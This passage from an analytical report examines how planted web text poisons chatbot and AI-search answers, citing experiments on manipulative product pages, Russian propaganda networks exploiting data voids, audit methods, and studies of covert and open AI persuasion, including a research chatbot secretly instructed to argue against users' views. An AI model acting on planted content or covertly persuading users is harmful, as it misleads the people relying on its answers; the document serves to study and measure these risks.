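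Planted text probably did so much better at Cornell Tech because those agents only had to add something. An invented restaurant can be added to a list of real ones without contradicting any source, and the researchers counted a report as a success if it mentioned the name at all. A wrong stair width, however, has to replace the right one. A small side test by He fits this explanation. In three cases, the planted passage was a false notice that a rule had been amended, and all 18 answers repeated the notice, often next to the correct value. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different systems, models and definitions of success. If the explanation is right, an attacker can add a claim to an answer more easily than overturn one that good sources support. Most of what the Pravda network publishes about the war in Ukraine has to displace well-supported claims, because news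 agencies cover the same events.

Poisoning might also damage answers that the attacker never meant to touch. In a test on questions that no planted passage addressed, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower than with the clean documents, since 13 answers went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. The result is inconclusive, because with numbers this small the true effect could be anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 9 points. Anyone predicting an attack's consequences would need to account for such damage, because it would affect people the attacker had no reason to think about.

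### Rivals who cancel each other out

So far, the planted text has competed only with honest sources, but several parties may try to manipulate the same answer when money or power is at stake. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They set up web pages for invented products, added to some of them text meant to sway the language model, and asked two commercial search assistants, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations.

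When there was only one manipulator, the share of Bing's answers recommending an invented camera rose from 34.0 to 59.4 percent, while real cameras from established brands stayed at 57.9 percent. Of two comparable invented cameras, the manipulated one was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended.

The researchers then took four competing products and manipulated the results on behalf of more and more of them. Products that weren't promoted this way lost ground to those that were, so every seller had a reason to join in, whatever the others did. But once the practice had spread, all four products got fewer recommendations than if nobody had started, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, the Anthropic model that Perplexity used, often refused to recommend anything when it was given several manipulated pages.

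An attacker's success therefore depends partly on how many others are trying the same thing, which the attacker can't control and may not know. The results are from early-2024 systems, and Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem. Nestaas and colleagues told the assistants to look at the test site because its pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. Their rates therefore measure what happens once an assistant reads a page, and the Cornell Tech results suggest that getting the page read is often harder.

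### An invented hot-dog champion

An attacker can succeed completely in changing an AI system's answers and still gain little, as a harmless test on the live web shows. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In early 2026, he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

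Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Anthropic's Claude didn't pick up the claim, and that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. One page could supply the whole answer because nobody else had written about such an obscure topic. For Germain's question, A was close to 1 in two companies' products and Q was close to zero.

Germain could not control what happened next. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried nearly the same thing a short time later, publishing an article that ranked her first after a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks the main reason was that his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his ranking, even though the BBC report made clear that it was false. Exposing the hoax may have strengthened it for a while. By the time Gizmodo checked, however, Google was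 answering that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT dismissed the story as fake when pressed.

### A sanctioned Russian operation

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examines a case with higher stakes than Germain's hot dog example. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the trade of getting content into AI answers.) They studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the European Union has sanctioned. According to Euronews (2026), they selected 50 of the foundation's narratives from ten articles, including a claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

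The researchers collected 3,000 responses from five leading models. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6 percent of the responses served the operation's aims, and another 30.9 percent engaged with its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The remaining 52 percent or so directly rebutted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In one failure, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about senior Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining at state power stations, and cited the foundation as its source.

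About one response in six is a serious failure rate for claims of this kind. But the researchers built their test around the operation's own stories, so the figure applies to people who already ask about those stories. The share of all chatbot answers about Ukraine that contain Russian propaganda must be far smaller. The 30.9 percent also isn't a rate of endorsement, because a response can fail to warn about a source without endorsing its claims.

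The rate appears to be much higher where reliable reporting is missing. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), covers topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On the contested topics, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent. Demos and GDI counted different things, so the gap between 17 and 70 percent only roughly indicates how much good coverage helps. The gap is consistent with the supplement questions and the hot-dog ranking, where planted text did best when it had little to compete with. Neither Demos's figures nor GDI's measure how often real users ask such questions.

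## Who asks, in which language and with what question

An altered answer affects only the people who ask a question that brings it out. The share of all conversations that an attack affects is therefore a sum over every question people put to the system:

share affected = Σ f(q) × a(q)

Here f(q) is the share of conversations in which someone asks question q, and a(q) is the probability that planted material alters the answer. The f(q) values make up the query distribution. An attacker who publishes more text, or places it better, may raise a(q) for some questions. But this affects almost no conversations when f(q) is close to zero, as it was for Germain's question about hot dogs.

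f(q) depends on what users want to know, and outsiders can't see it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows which broad topics ChatGPT users raise and how this varies by age, but it doesn't list their questions. An attacker can ask a chatbot a question and read the answer, but can't find out whether ten or ten million other people asked the same thing. Public data on web searches is a rough substitute, since people don't necessarily ask a chatbot what they would type into a search engine. Researchers face the same obstacle, so Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

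### How many people ask about politics

A minority of people use chatbots for news, but their share is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people in its international survey do so every week, up from 7 percent in 2025, but only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in August 2025, while 75 percent never did. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) put those figures at 19 and 61 percent by July 2026. Differences between the two pollsters may explain some of that change, but AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) also found a rise. It reports that 11 percent of US adults get information about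 the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6 percent in 2024.

Some groups are more likely than others to ask chatbots about news and politics. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17 percent of the youngest age group used chatbots for news every week, compared with 5 percent of the oldest. The rate was also higher among the heaviest news consumers (18 percent) and among people on the far left (16 percent) and far right (15 percent). In May 2026, 15 percent of registered US voters planned to use chatbots for political information, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. These polls all sample the general public, so they provide little evidence of what a minister's adviser asks.

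Many more people probably read AI answers without ever opening a chatbot. To check a story about the midterm elections, 37 percent of Americans start with an internet search and only 4 percent with a chatbot, according to AP-NORC. Search engines now put an AI summary above the results of many searches, so polls about chatbots understate the audience for AI answers.

Polls also count people rather than conversations, and most people use chatbots mainly for things other than politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) had language models classify users' messages in 4.30 million real conversations from three collections, covering 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9 percent of all the conversations and in 3.3 percent of those in WildChat, the largest collection. Zu defines politics broadly, including help with benefits and court documents as well as questions about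 parties and wars. Elections and voting accounted for only 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations.

Even these shares may be too high. When people checked a sample of messages, they rejected 23 percent of those the classifier had marked as political, while the classifier missed only 8 percent of the messages people considered political. The collections also aren't representative of all users. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations recorded, and in a collection of conversations that users chose to make public, 18.7 percent were political.

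What people ask also varies by place and over time. Politics came up in 2.3 percent of WildChat conversations from North America, 4.0 percent from Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and 5.8 percent from sub-Saharan Africa. Political conversations from Eastern Europe and Central Asia were more often about war and diplomacy. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, American users stated more opinions in their political conversations and used more heated language, though Zu found no large increase in how often they raised politics. How often people ask about the subject of a planted article, and how they ask, could therefore differ considerably between Nairobi and Chicago, or between October and November.

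### What an audit measures

Most published figures on AI systems and propaganda come from audits, in which testers choose the questions and count the bad answers. In the best-known audit, from March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten leading AI tools on false claims from the Pravda network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5 percent of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.2 percent debunked it, and 18.2 percent were inconclusive.

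Like the Demos figures, the 33 percent is an average of a(q) over questions that the testers built around the propagandists' own claims. It doesn't measure f(q), so it doesn't show how often real users get such an answer. It therefore doesn't mean that a third of what chatbots tell people about Ukraine is Russian propaganda.

The share of answers altered in a test can be far higher than the share of all conversations affected. In an invented example, 0.2 percent of conversations touch a certain topic and planted material alters 5 percent of the answers on it, so the attack affects 1 conversation in 10,000 (0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001). Suppose also that nine in ten questions on the topic are general, with 2 percent of the answers altered, and that one in ten closely matches a planted story, with 32 percent altered. The average is still 5 percent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5). An auditor who tests only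 the closely matching questions would correctly report a rate of 32 percent, which is 3,200 times the share of conversations affected. A small share can still mean many people. If this imaginary service handled 100 million conversations a day, it would give 10,000 altered answers daily.

NewsGuard's later reports don't show whether the Pravda network is doing better or worse, because they tested false claims about topics in the news, whereas the March 2025 audit tested claims from that one Russian network. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. By January 2026, the rate was just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January audit also covered only ten claims, so a single claim that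 fooled every chatbot would have added 10 percentage points to the rate.

The most recent test involving NewsGuard had a more reassuring result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions in English about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. They also left the stories unchallenged less often than an ordinary page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either, with large differences between companies. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half.

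Google replied that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. It is well placed to judge this because it has records of what people ask, but it also has an interest in saying so, and the statement NPR quotes gives no number. After NPR contacted the companies, Google updated some of its answers, and Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. A published audit can therefore be out of date by the time anyone, including an attacker, reads it.

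The scoring rules can change the result as much as the questions do. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author works as an expert judge for Forum AI, reports that Forum AI found 90 percent of chatbot answers about the US midterms flawed. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, showed a partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 90 percent rate is nearly three times NewsGuard's 33 percent, but an answer could fail Forum AI's test without repeating propaganda.

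Data from real users is much less alarming, although it measures something slightly different. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where people compare AI search systems. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9 percent were to news outlets. Of the news citations with a quality rating, 90 to 96 percent went to high-quality outlets, depending on the company. Outlets rated as low-quality, which include ordinary commercial sites such as indiatimes.com, therefore received less than 1 percent of all citations.

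Visitors to a comparison website aren't typical users, and most of them asked about subjects like technology, sport and entertainment. An answer that cites a good source can also be wrong. Another 10 percent of the citations went to social media, which Yang's ratings don't cover. The Cornell Tech experiment suggests that an attacker might prefer to plant text there. Still, low-quality news sites played a very small part in the answers these users received, which an audit built from false claims can't show.

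### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, from both Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned broad claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers ran four separate copies of each chatbot in each city to see how much the answers varied, which gave them 416 answers.

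Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and Gemini produced about two thirds of those. Pravda sites appeared as a source in 34 answers (8 percent), nearly all from Copilot, but only four used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. About a third were less careful and treated the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports.

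The repeated runs show how much a chatbot's answer depends on chance. Two copies given the same question disagreed about the false claim only 3 to 4 percent of the time for three of the chatbots, and 17 percent of the time for Gemini. These rates are low partly because the chatbots rarely supported a false claim at all. Gemini did so in 13.5 percent of its answers, which, with its 17 percent disagreement rate, implies that when one copy supported a false claim, another did so only a little more than a third of the time. Even an attacker who knew exactly who would ask, and in what words, couldn't be sure what answer that person would get.

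All 34 citations of Pravda network sites came from the 320 answers to the ten narrow questions, and none came from the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material.

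Their evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the contrast between grooming and data voids. Three broad questions are too few to rule out a small effect on mainstream topics. And if a network fills the web with stories that nobody else covers, a chatbot that repeats one of them serves the network's purpose, whether the cause is called grooming or a data void. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids deliberately. They doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subject. But the network could benefit from data voids even if it doesn't intend to target them.

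They also criticise NewsGuard's audit itself. They say NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The first complaint matters most, because nobody can repeat the audit without the questions. The last is harder to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked claims separately.

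NewsGuard argues that the Pravda network has "successfully injected" Russian narratives into leading American AI tools, and its audit does show that these tools could repeat them. Narrow questions are a sensible way to test whether planted text can reach a model's answers at all. The NPR test also addresses some of the criticism, since NPR scored the answers itself and published its rules. NPR adds that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found a similar range of failure rates with similar claims. However, NewsGuard launched a paid service to protect language models from foreign influence operations when it released the audit, so alarming results help its business. That is another reason to want the full list of questions, though it doesn't make the 33 percent figure wrong.

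GDI's test of thinly covered topics also shows how much one model's answers can vary. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media reported that it had, and mainstream outlets reported nothing because, according to GDI, it hadn't happened. GDI asked Mistral Large this question eight times and got four kinds of answer. Some presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry without comment, some added a warning, and some found no evidence for it.

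GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way (in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers). The sample is small, but removing bad sources doesn't seem to help much when there are no good ones to replace them, possibly because the false claim then comes from another site.

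### One election in three languages

The largest study of language differences found a different pattern. For the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited body in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. When the questions were in Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The rates varied considerably between assistants.

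Two neighbours in Riga could therefore ask about the same election and receive quite different sources, only because one of them writes in Russian. No attacker has to identify the Russian speaker for this to happen. Someone could also deliberately choose a language to reach its speakers, but the study found little sign of such planning. If someone had timed a campaign for the election, the rate might have risen as the vote approached, but it didn't. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants find and select sources. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election gave 20.9 percent for Russian, so the problem isn't confined to Latvia, although Latvia's Russian-language media seem to make it worse. The findings don't rule out a role for Moscow, because it has spent years trying to influence Russian speakers abroad through those media, and a steady effort would produce no rise before an election.

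The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the citations of hostile-state sources, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. If each affected answer contained one such citation, and the 1 percent also held for Russian, the network would have appeared in about one Russian-language answer in 290. This figure is rough because an answer can cite several sources, but it is low for a network that publishes millions of articles a year.

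The answers were generally factual. Citing a Russian ministry isn't making a false claim, so the 34.6 percent isn't comparable to NewsGuard's 33 percent, which counts false claims. The researchers were concerned that the assistants rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated, so a reader might follow a link without knowing who runs the site. Because the researchers chose the questions, their rates don't show how many Russian-speaking Latvians asked an assistant about the election.

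The data-void explanation conflicts with the finding that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Alyukov and colleagues, by contrast, found Pravda sites only in answers to narrow questions. The two studies may have measured different things. A covert site with hardly any readers may appear in answers only where it has no competition, while a large state news agency covers every major event and ranks well in Russian. There may also be plenty of reliable material on a topic in Latvian or English but much less in Russian, so that a topic that is well documented overall is poorly documented for someone asking in Russian. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet, but it would be a mistake to assume that only obscure questions bring up state propaganda outlets.

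In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reported that almost a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. According to Ridl, a publication on Russian affairs, the language of the question had only a marginal effect. ISD tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian but not Russian, so this result is compatible with the Latvian study if the important difference is between Russian and other languages. The subject of the question mattered more, and the chatbots cited these sources far more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about refugees.

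The user's attitude can matter too. ISD found that questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to bring up Russian state sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared users who asked as fact-checkers with users who asked as believers in a claim. This difference had a small but statistically significant effect on the credibility of the sources cited, and the choice of assistant had a larger effect. An attacker would therefore need to know each person's language, topic, assistant and point of view to predict who receives an altered answer.

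### Making people ask

An attacker can sometimes prompt people to ask a question. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

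A scandal like this makes people ask a question that nobody was asking the day before. Some people who see the video will want to check it. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news already ask them whether a source is reliable. The attacker has thus raised both f(q) and a(q), at a time when reliable reporting may not exist yet. This is an exception to the claim that attackers have no influence over what people ask.

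This exception is limited because the video must first reach an audience by ordinary means, and its makers can't choose which viewers check it or which tool they use. The opportunity may also be short. The chatbots in NPR's test mostly rejected the false stories, but those claims had circulated for up to seven months and NewsGuard had already fact-checked them. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers on such questions once the articles enter the training data, but that may be too late for a vote two weeks away.

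## How much weight readers give the answer

The last of the four factors, W, is the weight that readers give an altered answer. As a formula:

weight on advice = (final opinion − first opinion) ÷ (advice − first opinion)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 percent risk that a supplier will go bankrupt. A chatbot puts the risk at 70 percent, and the official settles on 49 percent. The official has moved 9 of the 30 points toward the chatbot's figure, which is a weight of 0.3. Someone who ignores the chatbot has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts its figure has a weight of 1. This measure requires an initial estimate and numerical answers, so it suits forecasts and prices. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers usually count how often people follow the advice.

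Psychologists have long measured this weight, mostly with human advisers. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when the adviser sounded expert. The participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. The average of two independent estimates is usually better than either, so moving halfway would often be sensible, but people tend to favour their own estimate. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) describes the same habit among doctors.

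The 32 percent should interest an attacker most, since even advisers who sounded unreliable moved people almost a third of the way toward their advice. These averages also vary much less than the other factors. A good reputation raises the weight by half, whereas one question can be thousands of times as common as another.

People seem to give AI advice roughly the same weight as human advice when the advice is only a number. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively, too close to rank the sources in such a small sample. A calculation that gives more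 influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast produced 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. Any single value of W for AI advice is therefore rough.

### Expertise, feedback and stakes

Experts resist bad advice better than beginners, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A chatbot that is usually right builds trust in much the same way, though few are wrong as often as 12 times in 40.

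The weight readers give an answer also depends on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI adviser that commented on every personal-finance decision with one that gave equally good advice but stayed silent on some decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more advice from the selective adviser, while people who didn't tended to accept less. A developer who makes a chatbot decline more questions could therefore raise W for some readers and lower it for others without an attacker knowing.

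People could learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. The model had argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two models were equally persuasive.

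Someone who asks a chatbot about corruption in Kyiv rarely gets such feedback. A false answer may never harm them, so they have no reason to trust the next one less. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed language models more often than human advisers (83 versus 65 percent), whereas Liu and Sinchaisri found that people gave both similar weight. The results may differ because Jones and colleagues' models gave arguments in conversation, and a bare hint from the same kind of model persuaded far fewer people.

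Higher stakes may lead readers to use AI advice more appropriately. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), crowdworkers trying to spot fake reviews did so when they had more money to lose. But care helps only if readers have some way to tell good advice from bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. Planted text is most likely to alter answers in data voids, where readers will also find answers hardest to check, so A and W may both be high for the same questions.

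It is less clear how often a changed opinion leads to a changed decision. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. After discussing personal matters with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent of participants said they had followed its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but neither kind changed how much they donated.

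### A second source

Liu and Sinchaisri also showed participants two AI recommendations at once. In their final forecasts, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the official system and 0.28 to the personal assistant. The personal assistant's weight, calculated the same way, had been 0.55 when it was the only source, so adding a second, independent source roughly halved its influence.

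This protection disappears if both systems have picked up the same planted claim. Their combined weight was 0.65, so two poisoned answers would move the reader at least as far as one. In the Cornell Tech experiment, two of the research agents kept retrieving many of the same forum pages, which shows that this can happen.

Many people don't look for a second source. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the personal assistant's advice, they obtained it in 50.7 percent of rounds. With ten characters and only a few seconds to type them, the share fell to 24.6 percent. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in ten rounds, and three obtained it every time.

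In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar split among 199 people who answered factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could check its answers anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded where they looked. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and their existing trust in chatbots predicted this better than anything about the answer. A warm style also made people agree with wrong answers more often. People who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers didn't assign people to either tool, so this difference may reflect who chose which one.

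PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports an even higher rate of deference. Participants who chose to open a chatbot while solving puzzles followed its correct answers more than 90 percent of the time and its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Those who opened it may have been the ones without an answer of their own, so they would have had little to compare its advice with.

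### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All the experiments above presented people with advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that depended on the conversations people happened to have. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, including web search and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option.

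In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. These volunteers were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. After they had used the chatbot for about a month, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
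- A control group of 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about UBI when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if there was no natural opening. The researchers paid participants in every group to hold at least ten conversations a week.

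Universal basic income (UBI) came up in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share who had encountered UBI to 60 percent by the end.

The main measure averaged three questions about UBI. The table gives the shift towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them. The standard deviation describes how widely people's opinions varied.

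| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, three questions | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Velez and colleagues describe the open conversation as about ten times as effective. That ratio comes from the effects in standard deviations (0.36 ÷ 0.034 is about 10.6), and the five-point scale gives nearly the same ratio. The effects in percentage points, 21 and 1, come from a later analysis of only one of the three questions. It counted support as a vote for the policy, and neutral answers and opposition as votes against. The covert result on that measure is compatible with no effect, so dividing 21 by 1 doesn't give a meaningful ratio. Ten is the better estimate, but it is still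 rough because the interval for the covert effect starts at about zero.

Most of this tenfold gap came from the weakness of the message, not its limited reach. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If all the persuasion happened in those conversations, the effect on the people they reached was about 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the group. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the average effect, to about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

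The covert remarks were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had talked about a relevant subject within a day of the final survey, it was 0.099 standard deviations, although those people weren't a random group. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

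Dividing each shift in opinion by the distance participants could have moved towards the chatbot's position gives an approximate weight. Participants who disagreed with the chatbot or were neutral started two to four points from its end of the five-point scale. The open conversation produced a shift of 0.49 points, a weight of roughly 0.12 to 0.25. Among people whom the covert argument reached, the shift was about 0.09 points, a weight of 0.02 to 0.05. Both are below the usual weights for numerical advice, probably because people hold views on welfare more firmly than guesses about grant applications.

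People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

### Whether this is an upper bound for poisoning

Velez and colleagues' chatbot had several advantages that no outside attacker has. Its operators knew each person's opinion and could have it argue the other way, while a planted article pushes everyone in the same direction, including those who already agree. The chatbot could also raise the subject itself, whereas planted text about UBI mostly has to wait for somebody to ask. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they added features that gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up. An outsider would struggle to get an effect larger than 0.034 standard deviations from unrequested remarks about policy.

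That figure still isn't an upper bound for poisoning in general. The instruction kept the chatbot brief, but a poisoned answer to a reader's direct question can be false throughout. Poisoning can also plant claims about facts on which the reader has no earlier opinion, such as whether a minister took a bribe, and so has little to weigh the answer against. The participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which ordinary users don't expect. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources could have larger effects than their instruction did.

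A pilot they ran on the same chatbot is closer to poisoned retrieval. The researchers instructed the chatbot to tell some participants that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, and to steer its web searches towards favourable sources. The chatbot gave the other participants both sides. All participants were paid to discuss the topic, which removed most of the uncertainty about exposure. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the covert UBI test. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer distinguishable from zero after nine.

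The 0.034 figure includes all the people who never received the message, so it is best compared with the product Q × A × W. The pilot and the open conversation are better guides to W alone, but they are still imperfect, because a planted page can slant an answer but usually can't reply to a reader's objections.

### Persuasive conversations in the laboratory

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers arrange the conversation in advance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the models to persuade, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group.

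Part of this effect came from the conversation itself. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. An altered chatbot answer is more like the message when the reader doesn't follow up on it. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

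Giving the models personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. An attacker who plants the same text for everyone mostly gives up the ability to tailor arguments, but that ability is therefore worth less than people often assume. Training the models to persuade helped more, raising the effect by up to 51 percent, as did instructing them to persuade, which raised it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

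Newer models can be more persuasive than political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to load, so the comparison comes from an earlier study, in which an advertisement had an estimated effect of 5.9 points. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

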